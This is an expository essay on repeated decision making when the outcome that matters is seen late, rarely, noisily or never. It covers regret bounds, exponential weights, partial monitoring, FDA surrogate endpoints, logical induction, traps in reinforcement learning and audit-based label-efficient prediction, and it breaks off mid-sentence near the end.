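# Learning from proxies when the outcome that matters is never observed

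## Learning what works without ever seeing the result

Game theory, statistics and machine learning share a theory of repeated decisions. In this theory a decision maker, called the learner, must act over and over without knowing how things will turn out, and it adjusts its choices to what it has seen so far. The learner may be a person, a public body or a computer program. In the 1950s James Hannan and David Blackwell proved a result on which much of the theory is based. They showed that, whatever events occur, a learner can earn on average, over many rounds, about as much as it would have earned by sticking to the best single option throughout. Roughly, the learner tracks how each option performs and favours whichever has performed best.

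As Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz note in *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring*, Hannan and Blackwell assumed that the learner has full access to past outcomes. Many real learners never observe the outcome they care about, so they keep the strategies that appear to perform best on something they can measure. When does such a learner still approach the best available behaviour?

Hanawal, Szepesvari and Saligrama (2016), in *Sequential Learning without Feedback*, studied the choice between cheap and costly tests in airport security and medical diagnosis, where staff often cannot find out what the right answer was. They proved that a learner can succeed on a class of such problems if and only if some rule picks an optimal action for every problem in the class from the probabilities of the test results alone. A learner can therefore succeed without ever seeing the right answer, but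 not when two situations look identical to it and call for different actions.

The question arises in medicine, where a trial may measure a blood value or the size of a tumour because measuring survival would take too long. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a substitute a surrogate endpoint. Regulators expect it to predict how a patient feels, functions or survives, though it doesn't measure these directly. A charity that hopes to improve the next century faces the same question, because it can observe only the next few years. Clifton and DiGiovanni, two AI safety researchers, argue that results about long-run learning therefore offer little help with such aims. Forecasters face it when questions never resolve, such as what would have happened under a law that nobody passed. A person who rates a chatbot's advice usually judges how the advice reads, and often nobody checks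 later whether following it would have helped.

### A funder, two programmes and an unreliable indicator

Suppose a funder must back programme A or programme B in each round. The world is in one of two hidden states. A succeeds only in state 1 and B only in state 2, so exactly one of them would work in any given round, but the funder never finds out which. The funder does see an indicator that reads "favours A" or "favours B", though the reading can be wrong. The reading depends on the state and on chance, but not on which programme the funder backed.

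Let q be the share of rounds in state 1. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a funder that always backs A averages q per round, and one that always backs B averages 1 − q. With q = 0.7, those averages are 0.7 and 0.3, so A is the better choice. The funder doesn't know q, but to choose between the programmes it only needs to know whether q is above or below one half.

Here are ten rounds in which the funder simply alternates:

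| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State (hidden) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Programme backed | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Success (unseen) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indicator favours | A | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | B | A |

An *action* is what the learner does in a single round, and the funder has two to choose from. A *strategy* is a rule for choosing actions over many rounds, such as "always A", "alternate", or "back whatever the indicator favoured last time". A fixed strategy repeats one action forever, so the funder has only two fixed strategies. The *target outcome* is the result the learner cares about, even if no one ever observes it. For the funder, it is success. The *payoff* is what a round is worth to the learner, here 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The funder had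 four successes in ten rounds, so the total payoff was 4.

A *signal* is whatever the learner observes after acting: one reading per round, ten in all. The signal becomes a *proxy* once the funder treats it as a measure of success. Say the funder counts a round as good whenever the indicator favoured the programme it had backed. Its score is then 4 out of 10, which happens to equal the true count, although the two counts rest on different rounds. The proxy score leaves out a real success in round 5 and includes a failure in round 8. (A *surrogate*, in a narrower sense than the FDA's, is a proxy whose relation to the target outcome somebody has estimated on cases where both were visible. The funder has no such cases yet.)

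*Regret* is the payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the payoff obtained. "Always A" would have succeeded seven times, so the funder's regret is 7 − 4 = 3, or 0.3 per round. The proxy is wrong in two rounds, which is enough to give "always A" and "always B" the same score of 5, and the apparent regret is 1. A funder that trusted the proxy would conclude that the programmes were equally good, when A would have succeeded more than twice as often as B.

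Regret is a modest yardstick because it compares the funder only with the best fixed strategy. A funder that knew the states in advance and switched programmes to match would have scored 10. Regret can also be negative. If the states had run 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, alternating between the programmes would have earned 10 and either fixed strategy 5, for a regret of −5.

*Consistency* means that regret per round falls toward zero or below as rounds accumulate. A total regret of 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000 fits that pattern, since regret per round drops from 0.1 to 0.01. A funder whose regret stays at 0.3 per round is not consistent. *Hannan consistency* is consistency against every possible sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent picks to do damage. Regret here refers to the target outcome, so a funder that never sees success cannot compute its own regret or check from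 its records whether it is learning.

### Seen every time, late, on request or never

In Hannan and Blackwell's setting, the learner sees the outcome after every round. In a multi-armed bandit problem, the learner has slightly less information, because it sees the payoff of the action it took but not what the other actions would have yielded. Lugosi and colleagues report that Hannan consistency is still achievable in this case. The two settings would be equivalent for the funder, because if it saw A fail, it would know that the state was 2 and that B would have worked.

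Sometimes the learner sees the outcome, but late. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies regret when an adversary controls the outcomes and adds to it when the outcomes come from a fixed random process.

In practice "late" can slide into "never" without anyone deciding that it should. The FDA's accelerated approval pathway, which dates from 1992, lets a drug onto the market on the strength of a surrogate endpoint and then requires a confirmatory trial. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025), a medical news report on a research letter in the journal *JAMA*, covers the 50 such approvals outside cancer between 2013 and 2024. The median projected wait for the confirmatory trial was 4.64 years. Nineteen products had moved on to regular approval, nine of them because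 of clinical outcomes and ten because of surrogate measures, and seven products had used the same endpoint as in the original approval. For those seven, what counted as confirmation was a second look at the proxy. (The letter excluded unpublished data and trials run after the conversion, so somebody may have measured the clinical outcome since.)

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers a longer period, 1992 to 2020, and reports that nearly half of the drug indications with accelerated approval had no completed confirmatory trial. Other drugs receive regular approval up front on surrogate measures. Researchers quoted in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, object to this because it removes the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval requires. Anyone who files a case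 under "late" should ask who is collecting the outcome and by when.

A learner may also see the outcome only when it asks, and asking may be expensive. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, studied a forecaster that guesses the next element of a sequence and learns the true value only on request, which it cannot make too often. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that Hannan consistency needs remarkably few requests: their number has to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. The natural logarithm of a thousand is about 7 and that of a million about 14, so a thousandfold increase in rounds roughly doubles it. (That is a rate of growth. It doesn't mean that 14 requests suffice for a million rounds.)

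Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, add a proxy that the learner can see without using its observation budget. After acting and seeing the proxy, the learner decides whether to use part of that limited budget to observe the target outcome for that round. Regret is still measured on the target outcome. In one of their examples, the proxy has the same distribution whichever action is better, so it is useless by itself for choosing between them, but it identifies the rounds in which the target outcome would tell them apart. A learner that sees the proxy before deciding whether to observe the target can keep its total regret bounded, while one that must decide beforehand can have regret that grows with the number of rounds if the budget stays fixed. A proxy that could never replace the target outcome may therefore still be useful if the learner can sometimes observe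 that outcome.

The standard model for a learner that never observes the outcome is *partial monitoring*, a repeated decision problem in which the learner sees a signal but neither the outcome nor its own payoff. In *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025), the learner likewise observes a signal after each action that in general differs from the loss it has just incurred, and it never observes the loss. In *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011), both the loss and the signal are fixed functions of the action and the outcome, and the learner knows these functions. For the funder, this would mean knowing in advance how the indicator behaves in each state. A real funder with a new indicator may not know this, which would leave it worse off than the learner in the model.

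Without the indicator, the funder faces the problem that *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) presents as matching pennies in the dark. If the funder backs A in a share p of the rounds, its regret per round is 1 − p when every round is in state 1 and p when every round is in state 2. The larger of these is at least one half, and no amount of experience will bring it below that, because the funder observes the same things in both cases.

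Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, has reached a similar conclusion. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose rewards come from a human supervisor. When the supervisor leaves, the rewards stop appearing, but the task stays the same because the supervisor would have given the same rewards if present. The paper points out that if even one reward can never be observed, nobody can guarantee that the agent will converge to an optimal policy. In its example, an agent can go up to gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which is either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. If the agent can never observe any reward, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) classes the problem as hopeless,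 meaning that any policy could be optimal.

This result is compatible with that of Hanawal and colleagues, whose learner can succeed without ever seeing the truth, because the two make different assumptions about the signal. Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the agent sees either the true reward or nothing, so an unseen reward gives it no information. The tests in an airport or a clinic do provide information, because their results vary with the truth even though they are sometimes wrong.

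The trace may still not be good enough to show which programme is better, as in the funder's example. Suppose that 62 readings out of 100 favour A. Perhaps 70 rounds were in state 1 and the indicator was wrong in a fifth of the rounds in each state. That gives 56 correct readings for A plus 6 mistaken ones, and A is the better programme. Or perhaps only 40 rounds were in state 1, and the indicator read all of those correctly but misread 22 of the other 60. That also gives 62 readings for A, but B is better. The indicator's overall accuracy is about the same in both cases (20 errors against 22), and another thousand rounds with the same proportions would not distinguish them. If the funder knew that its indicator erred at the same rate in both states, and less than half the time, it could rule out the second case from the same readings and back A. With that assumption, the best action is *identified*,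 meaning that the distribution of what the funder can observe, together with what it assumes, determines the best action.

### What to check, and in what order

A funder in this position can ask the following questions about its own case, in order, because an early answer can make some of the later ones unnecessary.

1. What would the long-run guarantee require even if the funder saw every success and failure?
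2. Does it truly never see success, or does it see success late, seldom or through noise?
3. Given what it knows about the indicator's errors, do the readings settle whether q lies above or below one half?
4. If they don't, by what rule should it choose, and how much can that rule still secure?
5. Would more indicators help, and what would have to be true of their errors?
6. If someone has checked the indicator against real success in other places or years, does the relation hold here too?
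7. What happens to that relation once people start working to improve the readings?
8. If the readings are human judgements, how much of the result could the judges see?
9. Will there be further rounds in which to correct a mistake, and does a good record on visible results tell the funder anything about the ones it will never see?

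## What is guaranteed when the learner sees the outcome

Suppose the funder learns at the end of every round which programme would have worked. If the funder always backs the programme with the better record so far, and A when the records are level, an opponent who knows this rule can make every choice fail. In round 1 the funder backs A, so the opponent makes B work. B now leads, so in round 2 the funder backs B and the opponent makes A work. The records are then level again, and the cycle repeats. After 100 rounds the funder has no successes, while each fixed strategy would have had 50. Regret remains 0.5 per round however long this continues.

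Any deterministic plan fails in the same way, because an opponent who can predict the choice can make it the wrong one. Hannan and Blackwell's learner therefore sets a probability for each action and draws one at random. Their guarantee holds even in the setting that Lugosi and colleagues describe, where the environment may react to everything the learner has done so far but fixes the outcome before the draw.

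### The exponential-weights rule

The best-known strategy of this kind scores every action by the total payoff it would have earned so far. The learner then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × score). A larger η (eta) makes the learner favour high-scoring actions more strongly. When η is near zero, it chooses almost evenly. When η is very large, it nearly always picks the action with the highest score, which makes it predictable again.

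With η = 0.745 in the ten rounds from the earlier table, the funder starts out equally likely to back A or B. By round 10, A would have succeeded six times and B three, so the odds on A are exp(0.745 × 3), or about 9.3 to 1, and the funder backs A with probability 0.90. Over the ten rounds it can expect 5.6 successes, while "Always A" would have had 7, so the expected regret is about 0.14 per round.

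For N actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected regret per round is at most

ln N / (nη) + η/8.

Choosing η = √(8 ln N / n) turns this into √(ln N / (2n)), which is 0.19 for the funder's ten rounds. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) describes the small regret of this rule as perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning. The short proof below adapts the one in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012).

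1. Pick any action and call it j. In a given round, let p be the probability of j, r its payoff, and m the learner's own expected payoff, which is the average payoff of all the actions weighted by their probabilities. Let M be the same weighted average of exp(η × payoff). After the round, the rule multiplies p by exp(ηr) and divides by M, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The new probability is p′ = p · exp(ηr) / M. Taking logarithms gives ln M = ηr − (ln p′ − ln p).

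2. Now compare ln M with m. Think of ln M as a curve that depends on η. It starts at 0 with slope m. Its second derivative is always the variance of some quantity between 0 and 1, and such a variance cannot exceed 1/4. The curve therefore stays at or below ηm + η²/8. (This is Hoeffding's lemma.)

3. Put the two together: ηr − (ln p′ − ln p) ≤ ηm + η²/8. Rearranged, r − m ≤ η/8 + (ln p′ − ln p)/η.

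4. Add this up over n rounds. On the left stands the learner's total shortfall against j. On the right, η/8 appears n times, and the logarithms cancel in pairs until only the last and the first remain. The first probability was 1/N and the last cannot exceed 1, so their logarithms differ by at most ln N. The total shortfall is at most nη/8 + ln N/η. This holds for every j, including the best one, and dividing by n gives the bound.

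Step 3 shows why the rule works. The probability of j rises in any round where j beats the learner by more than η/8, but it starts at 1/N and cannot exceed 1.

With ten strategies and 100 rounds the bound is 0.107 per round, and with 1,000 rounds it is 0.034. The number of strategies matters much less than the number of rounds because it enters through a logarithm. With a million strategies and 1,000 rounds the bound is 0.083. These figures are for expected payoffs. Lugosi and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, unlucky draws add no more than √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) per round. At 95 per cent confidence and 1,000 rounds that is 0.039, for a total of about 0.073 with ten strategies. A learner that doesn't know n in advance can start with a small guess, then double it and restart each time that many rounds have passed, which multiplies the bound by a constant.

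The proof uses the true payoff of every action in every round. A funder could put its indicator readings into the same formula, and the proof would still hold, but for readings rather than successes. In the earlier case, 62 of 100 readings favoured A, although B would have worked in 60 rounds. The rule then settles on A, and its regret measured in readings goes to zero while the funder keeps losing 0.2 successes per round.

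### When only the chosen action's payoff is visible

A bandit learner cannot keep these scores, but it can estimate them. If it took an action that had probability p and received reward r, it enters r/p for that action and 0 for all the others. For example, suppose an action gives a reward of 0.6 and the learner takes it with probability 0.2. The entry is 3 in a fifth of the rounds on average and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.6. Every estimated score is right on average as long as every action has some chance of being chosen.

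The estimates are noisy, though, and an entry of 3 breaks step 2 of the proof, which needs payoffs between 0 and 1. We can fix this by using losses (one minus the payoff) and an inequality from *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for all x ≥ 0. This replaces η/8 with η/2 times the average squared entry, weighted by the learner's probabilities. If the learner takes an action with probability p and its loss is ℓ, the action adds p × (ℓ/p)² to that average when taken and nothing otherwise. Its expected contribution is therefore ℓ², which is at most 1, so all N actions together contribute at most N in expectation. After retuning η, the expected regret is at most √(2N ln N / n) per round.

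For ten actions and 1,000 rounds this comes to 0.21 instead of 0.034. A learner that sees only some of the payoffs can still reach 0.034, though it needs forty times as many rounds. Dividing by p corrects for how rarely the learner looks at an action, but it doesn't help a learner that never receives r.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

The guarantee for exponential weights compares the learner with a fixed list of strategies. Two later theories broaden the comparison to every strategy that a computer could run in reasonable time.

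*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers a reasoner who is unsure about mathematical statements. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A *deductive process*, such as a community of mathematicians submitting checked proofs, releases theorems over time. Traders buy and sell shares at the posted prices. Each trader is a program whose running time grows at most polynomially with the day number, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

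Each day, a trader's holdings are valued in every way consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, the trader makes 50 cents a day from then on. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable one exists for any deductive process.

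Such a reasoner can become confident in claims before they are proved. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. For each input n, someone can verify the claim "the output is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program, but this may take a very long time. A logical inductor comes to price the nth claim near a dollar by day n. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the underpriced claims and collect as each proof arrived. This argument holds however late the proofs are, as long as each one eventually arrives.

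The accuracy results also depend on feedback. The paper's calibration and unbiasedness theorems cover only *decidable* sentences, those that the deductive process will eventually prove or refute. Even for these, feedback matters. In one example, sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each cluster shares a single truth value that nobody can predict. The right price for each sentence when it comes up is 50 cents. Yet after a long run of true sentences, the reasoner's past prices look much too low, and after the next cluster they may look much too high. Garrabrant and colleagues could guarantee that average bias vanishes on such a sequence only for predictions spaced widely enough that the reasoner can learn each answer before making the next prediction.

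What about sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute? Here the guarantees are weaker but not empty:

- The price settles down to a limit. If it swung back and forth forever, a trader could buy low and sell high each time.
- The limit lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the simpler the sentence, the larger the guaranteed margin. If the price sank toward zero, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25, another for 12.5 and so on. It would never spend more than a dollar in total, and its possible winnings would have no ceiling.
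- The limiting prices fit together as probabilities. Suppose "φ or ψ" has a proof, but neither φ nor ψ ever will. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent 5 dollars on holdings worth at least 10 in every remaining case. Prices that low cannot last.

None of this determines where between 0 and 1 the price should settle. A trader that values a sentence at 0.7 when its price is 0.3 has no payout to wait for, unless the prices of related sentences give it something to trade against. For outcomes that stay hidden, a logical inductor's probabilities are stable and mutually consistent and don't settle at 0 or 1, but nothing in the theory makes them accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues also call their algorithm impractical, with poor bounds on how fast its prices improve, and it assigns probabilities without choosing actions.

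### Hypotheses that keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) defined a related standard for choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. The agent also has a set of *hypotheses*, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and attaches a figure to it, which the paper calls a promise.

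The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, to keep rejecting a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by taking the recommended option in some rounds and adding up reward minus promise. The paper calls this sum the hypothesis's record. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis forever only if that record falls without limit. For example, if a hypothesis promises 0.8 and the reward averages 0.5, its record is about −30 after 100 tests, so the agent can safely ignore it. If it had promised 0.5, its record would stay around zero, and the agent would eventually have to estimate at least 0.5.

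Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a known payment x and a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bet is worth 0.5.

One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises x. The payment is always x, so the agent's estimates must come to be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. Its record grows as it is tested, so the estimates must also come to be at least about 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of the two on average. If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent must average at least 0.6, which it can do only by taking the digit when x is 0.3 and the payment when x is 0.7.

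Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the winner collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. The total handed out per round shrinks toward zero, but each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, so even one with a poor record is eventually tested again.

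Both conditions and every settlement of the auction depend on the reward. If the reward stays hidden, the agent can't distinguish a hypothesis that predicts 0.9 and yields 0.1 from one that predicts 0.9 and yields 0.9. But unlike exponential weights, the agent never needs the rewards of options it did not take, and the theory doesn't define them. By design, the agent learns which option gives the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

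### Enough rounds, limited stakes and strategies worth copying

These results depend on repetition as well as on seeing the outcome. With ten strategies and a single round, the exponential-weights bound is 1.07, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.01 after about 11,500 rounds. A better rule would not help much. If a fair coin decides the state each time, any funder expects 50 successes in 100 rounds, but the programme that turns out luckier of the two will have had about 54 on average. Every possible learner therefore has an expected regret of about 0.04 per round, compared with the exponential-weights bound for this case of 0.059.

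The guarantee also requires payoffs to stay within known limits. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses between 0 and L, with L²η/8 in place of η/8. With η retuned for L, the bound grows in proportion to L. A funder whose programmes usually gain or lose about 1, but could once lose 1,000, needs a million times as many rounds to get the same guarantee per round as if 1 were the limit.

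The guarantee fails if there is no limit on the size of payoffs. Suppose payoffs are zero except in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when a coin toss awards one of two programmes a payoff equal to the round number. After round 1,000, the programme that won the latest prize has a total of at least 1,000. The learner can't foresee the tosses, so it expects to receive half of the 1,111 awarded so far, or 555.5. Its expected regret is therefore at least 0.44 per round, and it returns to at least that level at round 10,000 and at every later prize.

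The guarantee also depends on which strategies the learner is compared with. If the states run 1, 2, 1, 2, a learner can match both fixed strategies and still fail half the time. Adding "back whichever programme would have failed last round" to the list fixes this, and raises ln N only from 0.69 to 1.10. A longer list therefore requires few extra rounds, but it takes more computation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that meets their standard for every hypothesis computable within a given time limit cannot itself run within that limit.

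### Surroundings that react

The four-step proof allows the opponent to react to the learner's past choices. The bound still holds in that case, but it may no longer be useful. Regret compares the learner's payoff with what another action would have earned in each round, given the history that the learner's own choices produced. Playing the other action throughout would have produced a different history, to which the opponent might have responded differently.

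*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an example in which the opponent bases all later losses on the learner's first action. If that action was y, every action has a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise every action has a loss of 0. Suppose there are two actions and the learner picks its first by a coin toss. Over 1,000 rounds its expected loss is about 500, while a learner who always chose the action other than y would have lost nothing. Ordinary regret is still exactly zero, because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

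Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret* as a better measure. This is the learner's loss minus the loss it would have suffered by playing one fixed action throughout, with the opponent reacting to that action. Their example generalises, in that for every learner some opponent can force policy regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They also point out that a learner can keep ordinary regret low while losing every round. If some action always provokes the opponent into giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round, the learner can repeat that action forever. Its ordinary regret stays low because every action it is compared with also loses each round.

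The trouble can run the other way, so that good behaviour shows up as high regret. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer with two options. One pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, picks the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. An agent that always takes the 0.5 has a regret of 0.5 per round, because the other option "would have" paid 1, though no agent of this deterministic kind could ever collect it. Under their own standard the agent learns to take the 0.5. (If the agent can randomise independently of the offer, it can again achieve Hannan consistency. They find it implausible to require this, partly because keeping regret low can mean earning less.)

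They also show that two such agents can settle into cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where regret-minimising learners necessarily end up betraying each other. Cooperation is not guaranteed, because the theorem also allows almost any other pattern of play in which each agent gets more than it could secure alone.

Low policy regret is achievable if the opponent has a limited memory. For example, a programme might need one round of funding to get going, so that its payoff depends on the previous round's choice as well as the current one. Arora and colleagues modify an ordinary bandit algorithm so that it repeats each action for a block of rounds and then receives the block's average loss. After the first few rounds of a block, the opponent's memory contains only the current action, so the block's average loss is close to what it would be if that action were played forever.

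Learning is slower with this method. With two actions, a million rounds and a memory of one round, their formula gives blocks of about 47 rounds and a policy regret bound of 0.043 per round. The bandit bound they start from would give 0.003 per round for ordinary regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise treats ordinary regret as meaningful when the opponent ignores the learner's past actions, but without a natural interpretation when the opponent adapts to them.

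De Farias and Megiddo studied experts in reactive environments in 2006. According to Arora and colleagues, that work abandons regret and assumes that the learner can discover the true value of any constant action at any point in the game by repeating it for long enough. Both approaches rely on the effects of past actions fading, but in Arora and colleagues' one-line example they never fade.

### Traps

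A trap is a state from which no later choice can recover the lost payoff. Suppose a learner has 1,000 rounds and two options, a safe one that yields 0.6 each round and a risky one it has never tried. In world G, the risky option yields 1 every time. In world H, trying the risky option once makes both options yield 0 from that round on. The learner sees every payoff it receives, exactly and immediately.

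If the learner tries the risky option in round 10, it earns a total of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 in world H, whereas staying safe would have earned 600. The loss is 594.6, or about 0.59 per round. If it never tries the risky option, it loses nothing in world H but forgoes 400 in world G, or 0.4 per round.

The learner could hedge by trying the risky option in round 1 with probability x and otherwise never trying it. Its expected loss per round is then 0.4(1 − x) in world G and 0.6x in world H. The larger of these is smallest at x = 0.4, where both equal 0.24. Waiting doesn't improve on this, because the safe option yields 0.6 in both worlds, so choosing it gives no information about the risky one. Every strategy therefore has an expected loss of at least 0.24 per round in at least one of the worlds, however long the horizon.

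Ordinary regret does not reflect the damage, because it compares the learner's choice with the alternatives one round at a time. In world H, the safe option would have yielded a reward of 0.6 in round 10 and nothing afterwards, since every option yields zero by then. The learner's regret over 1,000 rounds is therefore 0.6, or 0.0006 per round, which is almost perfect by that measure.

A stronger-sounding ideal from reinforcement learning has a similar limitation. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its behaviour converges to the best possible. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that achieves this, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from exploring.

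But "best possible" in this definition means the best the agent can do from its current situation. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) observe in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent in a trap therefore counts as acting optimally, since nothing it could do there would be better.

They go on to prove that this ideal is dangerous to pursue. An agent that must succeed in every computable environment has to keep trying everything, because a course of action that has always failed might start to work later. So for any event, either the event eventually happens or the agent reaches a point after which it no longer gets recognisable chances to bring it about. When the event is the agent's own destruction, this means that with probability 1 the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated.

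The theorem assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues add that the conclusion holds for all existing agents of this type even without that assumption. Much reinforcement learning research avoids the difficulty by studying only environments where the agent can reach any state from any other, so that every mistake is reversible.

The proposed remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn and falls to zero over time. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple test environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it beat both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

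Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning takes a similar approach: the agent occasionally passes a decision to an adviser, which gives a regret bound even where traps exist. In the example with two worlds, a mentor who knows which world it is would solve the problem. If the mentor is merely cautious and always takes the safe option, Mentee's guarantee amounts to a reward of 0.6 per round in both worlds, and nobody finds out whether the risky option would have given 1.

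## Late, rare and noisy observation compared with none

The bounds so far assume that the learner sees exact payoffs at the end of every round. The learner can still be consistent, with regret per round falling toward zero, when readings of the payoffs are very noisy, arrive decades late or cover a tiny share of the rounds. Consistency is not guaranteed when the readings err in the same direction round after round, or when there are none.

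### Noise that averages to zero

Suppose programme A succeeds in 70 per cent of rounds and B in 30 per cent. Each round, the funder sees each programme's result, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The funder can learn almost nothing from a single reading. But over n rounds, A's true total leads B's by about 0.4n, while the accumulated error in the difference is typically about 14√n, so the lead grows faster than the error. After 100 rounds the lead is about 40 and the error about 140, but after 10,000 rounds they are about 4,000 and 1,400.

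Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014), in *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, proved a general result of this kind for a learner that adjusts its choices continuously over time. Its rule is much like exponential weights applied to noisy payoffs, except that η can change over time. The true payoffs may change in any way, even if an opponent chooses them. The learner is still consistent with probability 1 at any noise level, as long as η shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. If η shrinks like 1/√t, total regret grows no faster than √(t ln ln t).

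A constant η would also work if there were no noise. With noise, Bravo and Mertikopoulos's regret bound for a constant η grows in proportion to time. They conjecture, but could not prove, that such a learner may never eliminate its regret.

### Results that arrive late

Suppose instead that the readings are exact but each one arrives D rounds late. The learner can run D + 1 copies of the exponential-weights rule and use them in rotation. With D = 2, the first copy handles rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on. The result of round 1 arrives at the end of round 3, before that copy is used again in round 4.

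Each copy therefore works without delay on n/(D + 1) rounds, and its total regret over those rounds is at most √(n ln N / (2(D + 1))). The best fixed action overall cannot beat a copy's own best action on that copy's rounds, so the learner's total regret is at most the sum over all copies. Dividing that sum by n gives a regret per round of at most

√((D + 1) ln N / (2n)).

By this bound, a learner with delay D needs D + 1 times as many rounds to get the same guarantee. For a charity that chooses between two programmes once a year and sees the results immediately, the bound falls to 0.1 after 35 years. If each result arrives 30 years late, reaching 0.1 takes 1,074 years. If the delay is as long as the whole horizon, the bound for two programmes is 0.59, which is worse than the 0.5 that a coin toss guarantees. These figures are for the adversarial case. For a fixed random process, Joulani,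 György and Szepesvári show that delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it.

### Asking in a few random rounds

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues studied a forecaster that learns the outcome only on request, a problem known as label-efficient prediction. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, set out the method in full. Call each request an audit. In every round, the learner does the following:

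1. It draws an action with the exponential-weights probabilities.
2. It tosses a coin that lands heads with a small probability ε.
3. On heads, it observes the outcome, works out the loss of every action (one minus the payoff), divides each loss by ε and adds the result to that action's running total. On tails, it adds nothing.

As in the bandit estimates, dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it keeps the entries right on average. For a loss of ℓ, the average entry is ε × ℓ/ε + (1 − ε) × 0 = ℓ. Random audits therefore turn missing observations into noisy ones whose noise averages to zero.

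The coin must be independent of the outcome. Suppose the funder audits every tenth round, and B works in those rounds while A works in all the others, so every audit favours B. A funder that follows the audits succeeds in one round in ten, when "always A" would have succeeded in nine in ten. Relying on volunteered results can be just as misleading. If A would have worked in 700 rounds out of 1,000 and B in the other 300, but the funder learns of 5 per cent of A's successes and 20 per cent of B's, it ends up with 35 results for A and 60 for B.

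The regret bound follows from the earlier four-step proof, with the same change as for bandits. The average squared entry is now ε × (ℓ/ε)² = ℓ²/ε, which is at most 1/ε, so η/(2ε) takes the place of η/8. Expected regret per round is at most ln N/(nη) + η/(2ε). With the best choice of η this becomes

√(2 ln N / m),

where m = εn is the expected number of audits. The number of rounds has dropped out, so 1,000 audits give the same guarantee per round over ten thousand rounds as over ten million.

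Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also prove that no other method can do much better. With two actions and at most m audits, every learner has an expected regret of at least 0.14/√m per round on some sequence of outcomes. For the funder's two programmes, the two results give these figures:

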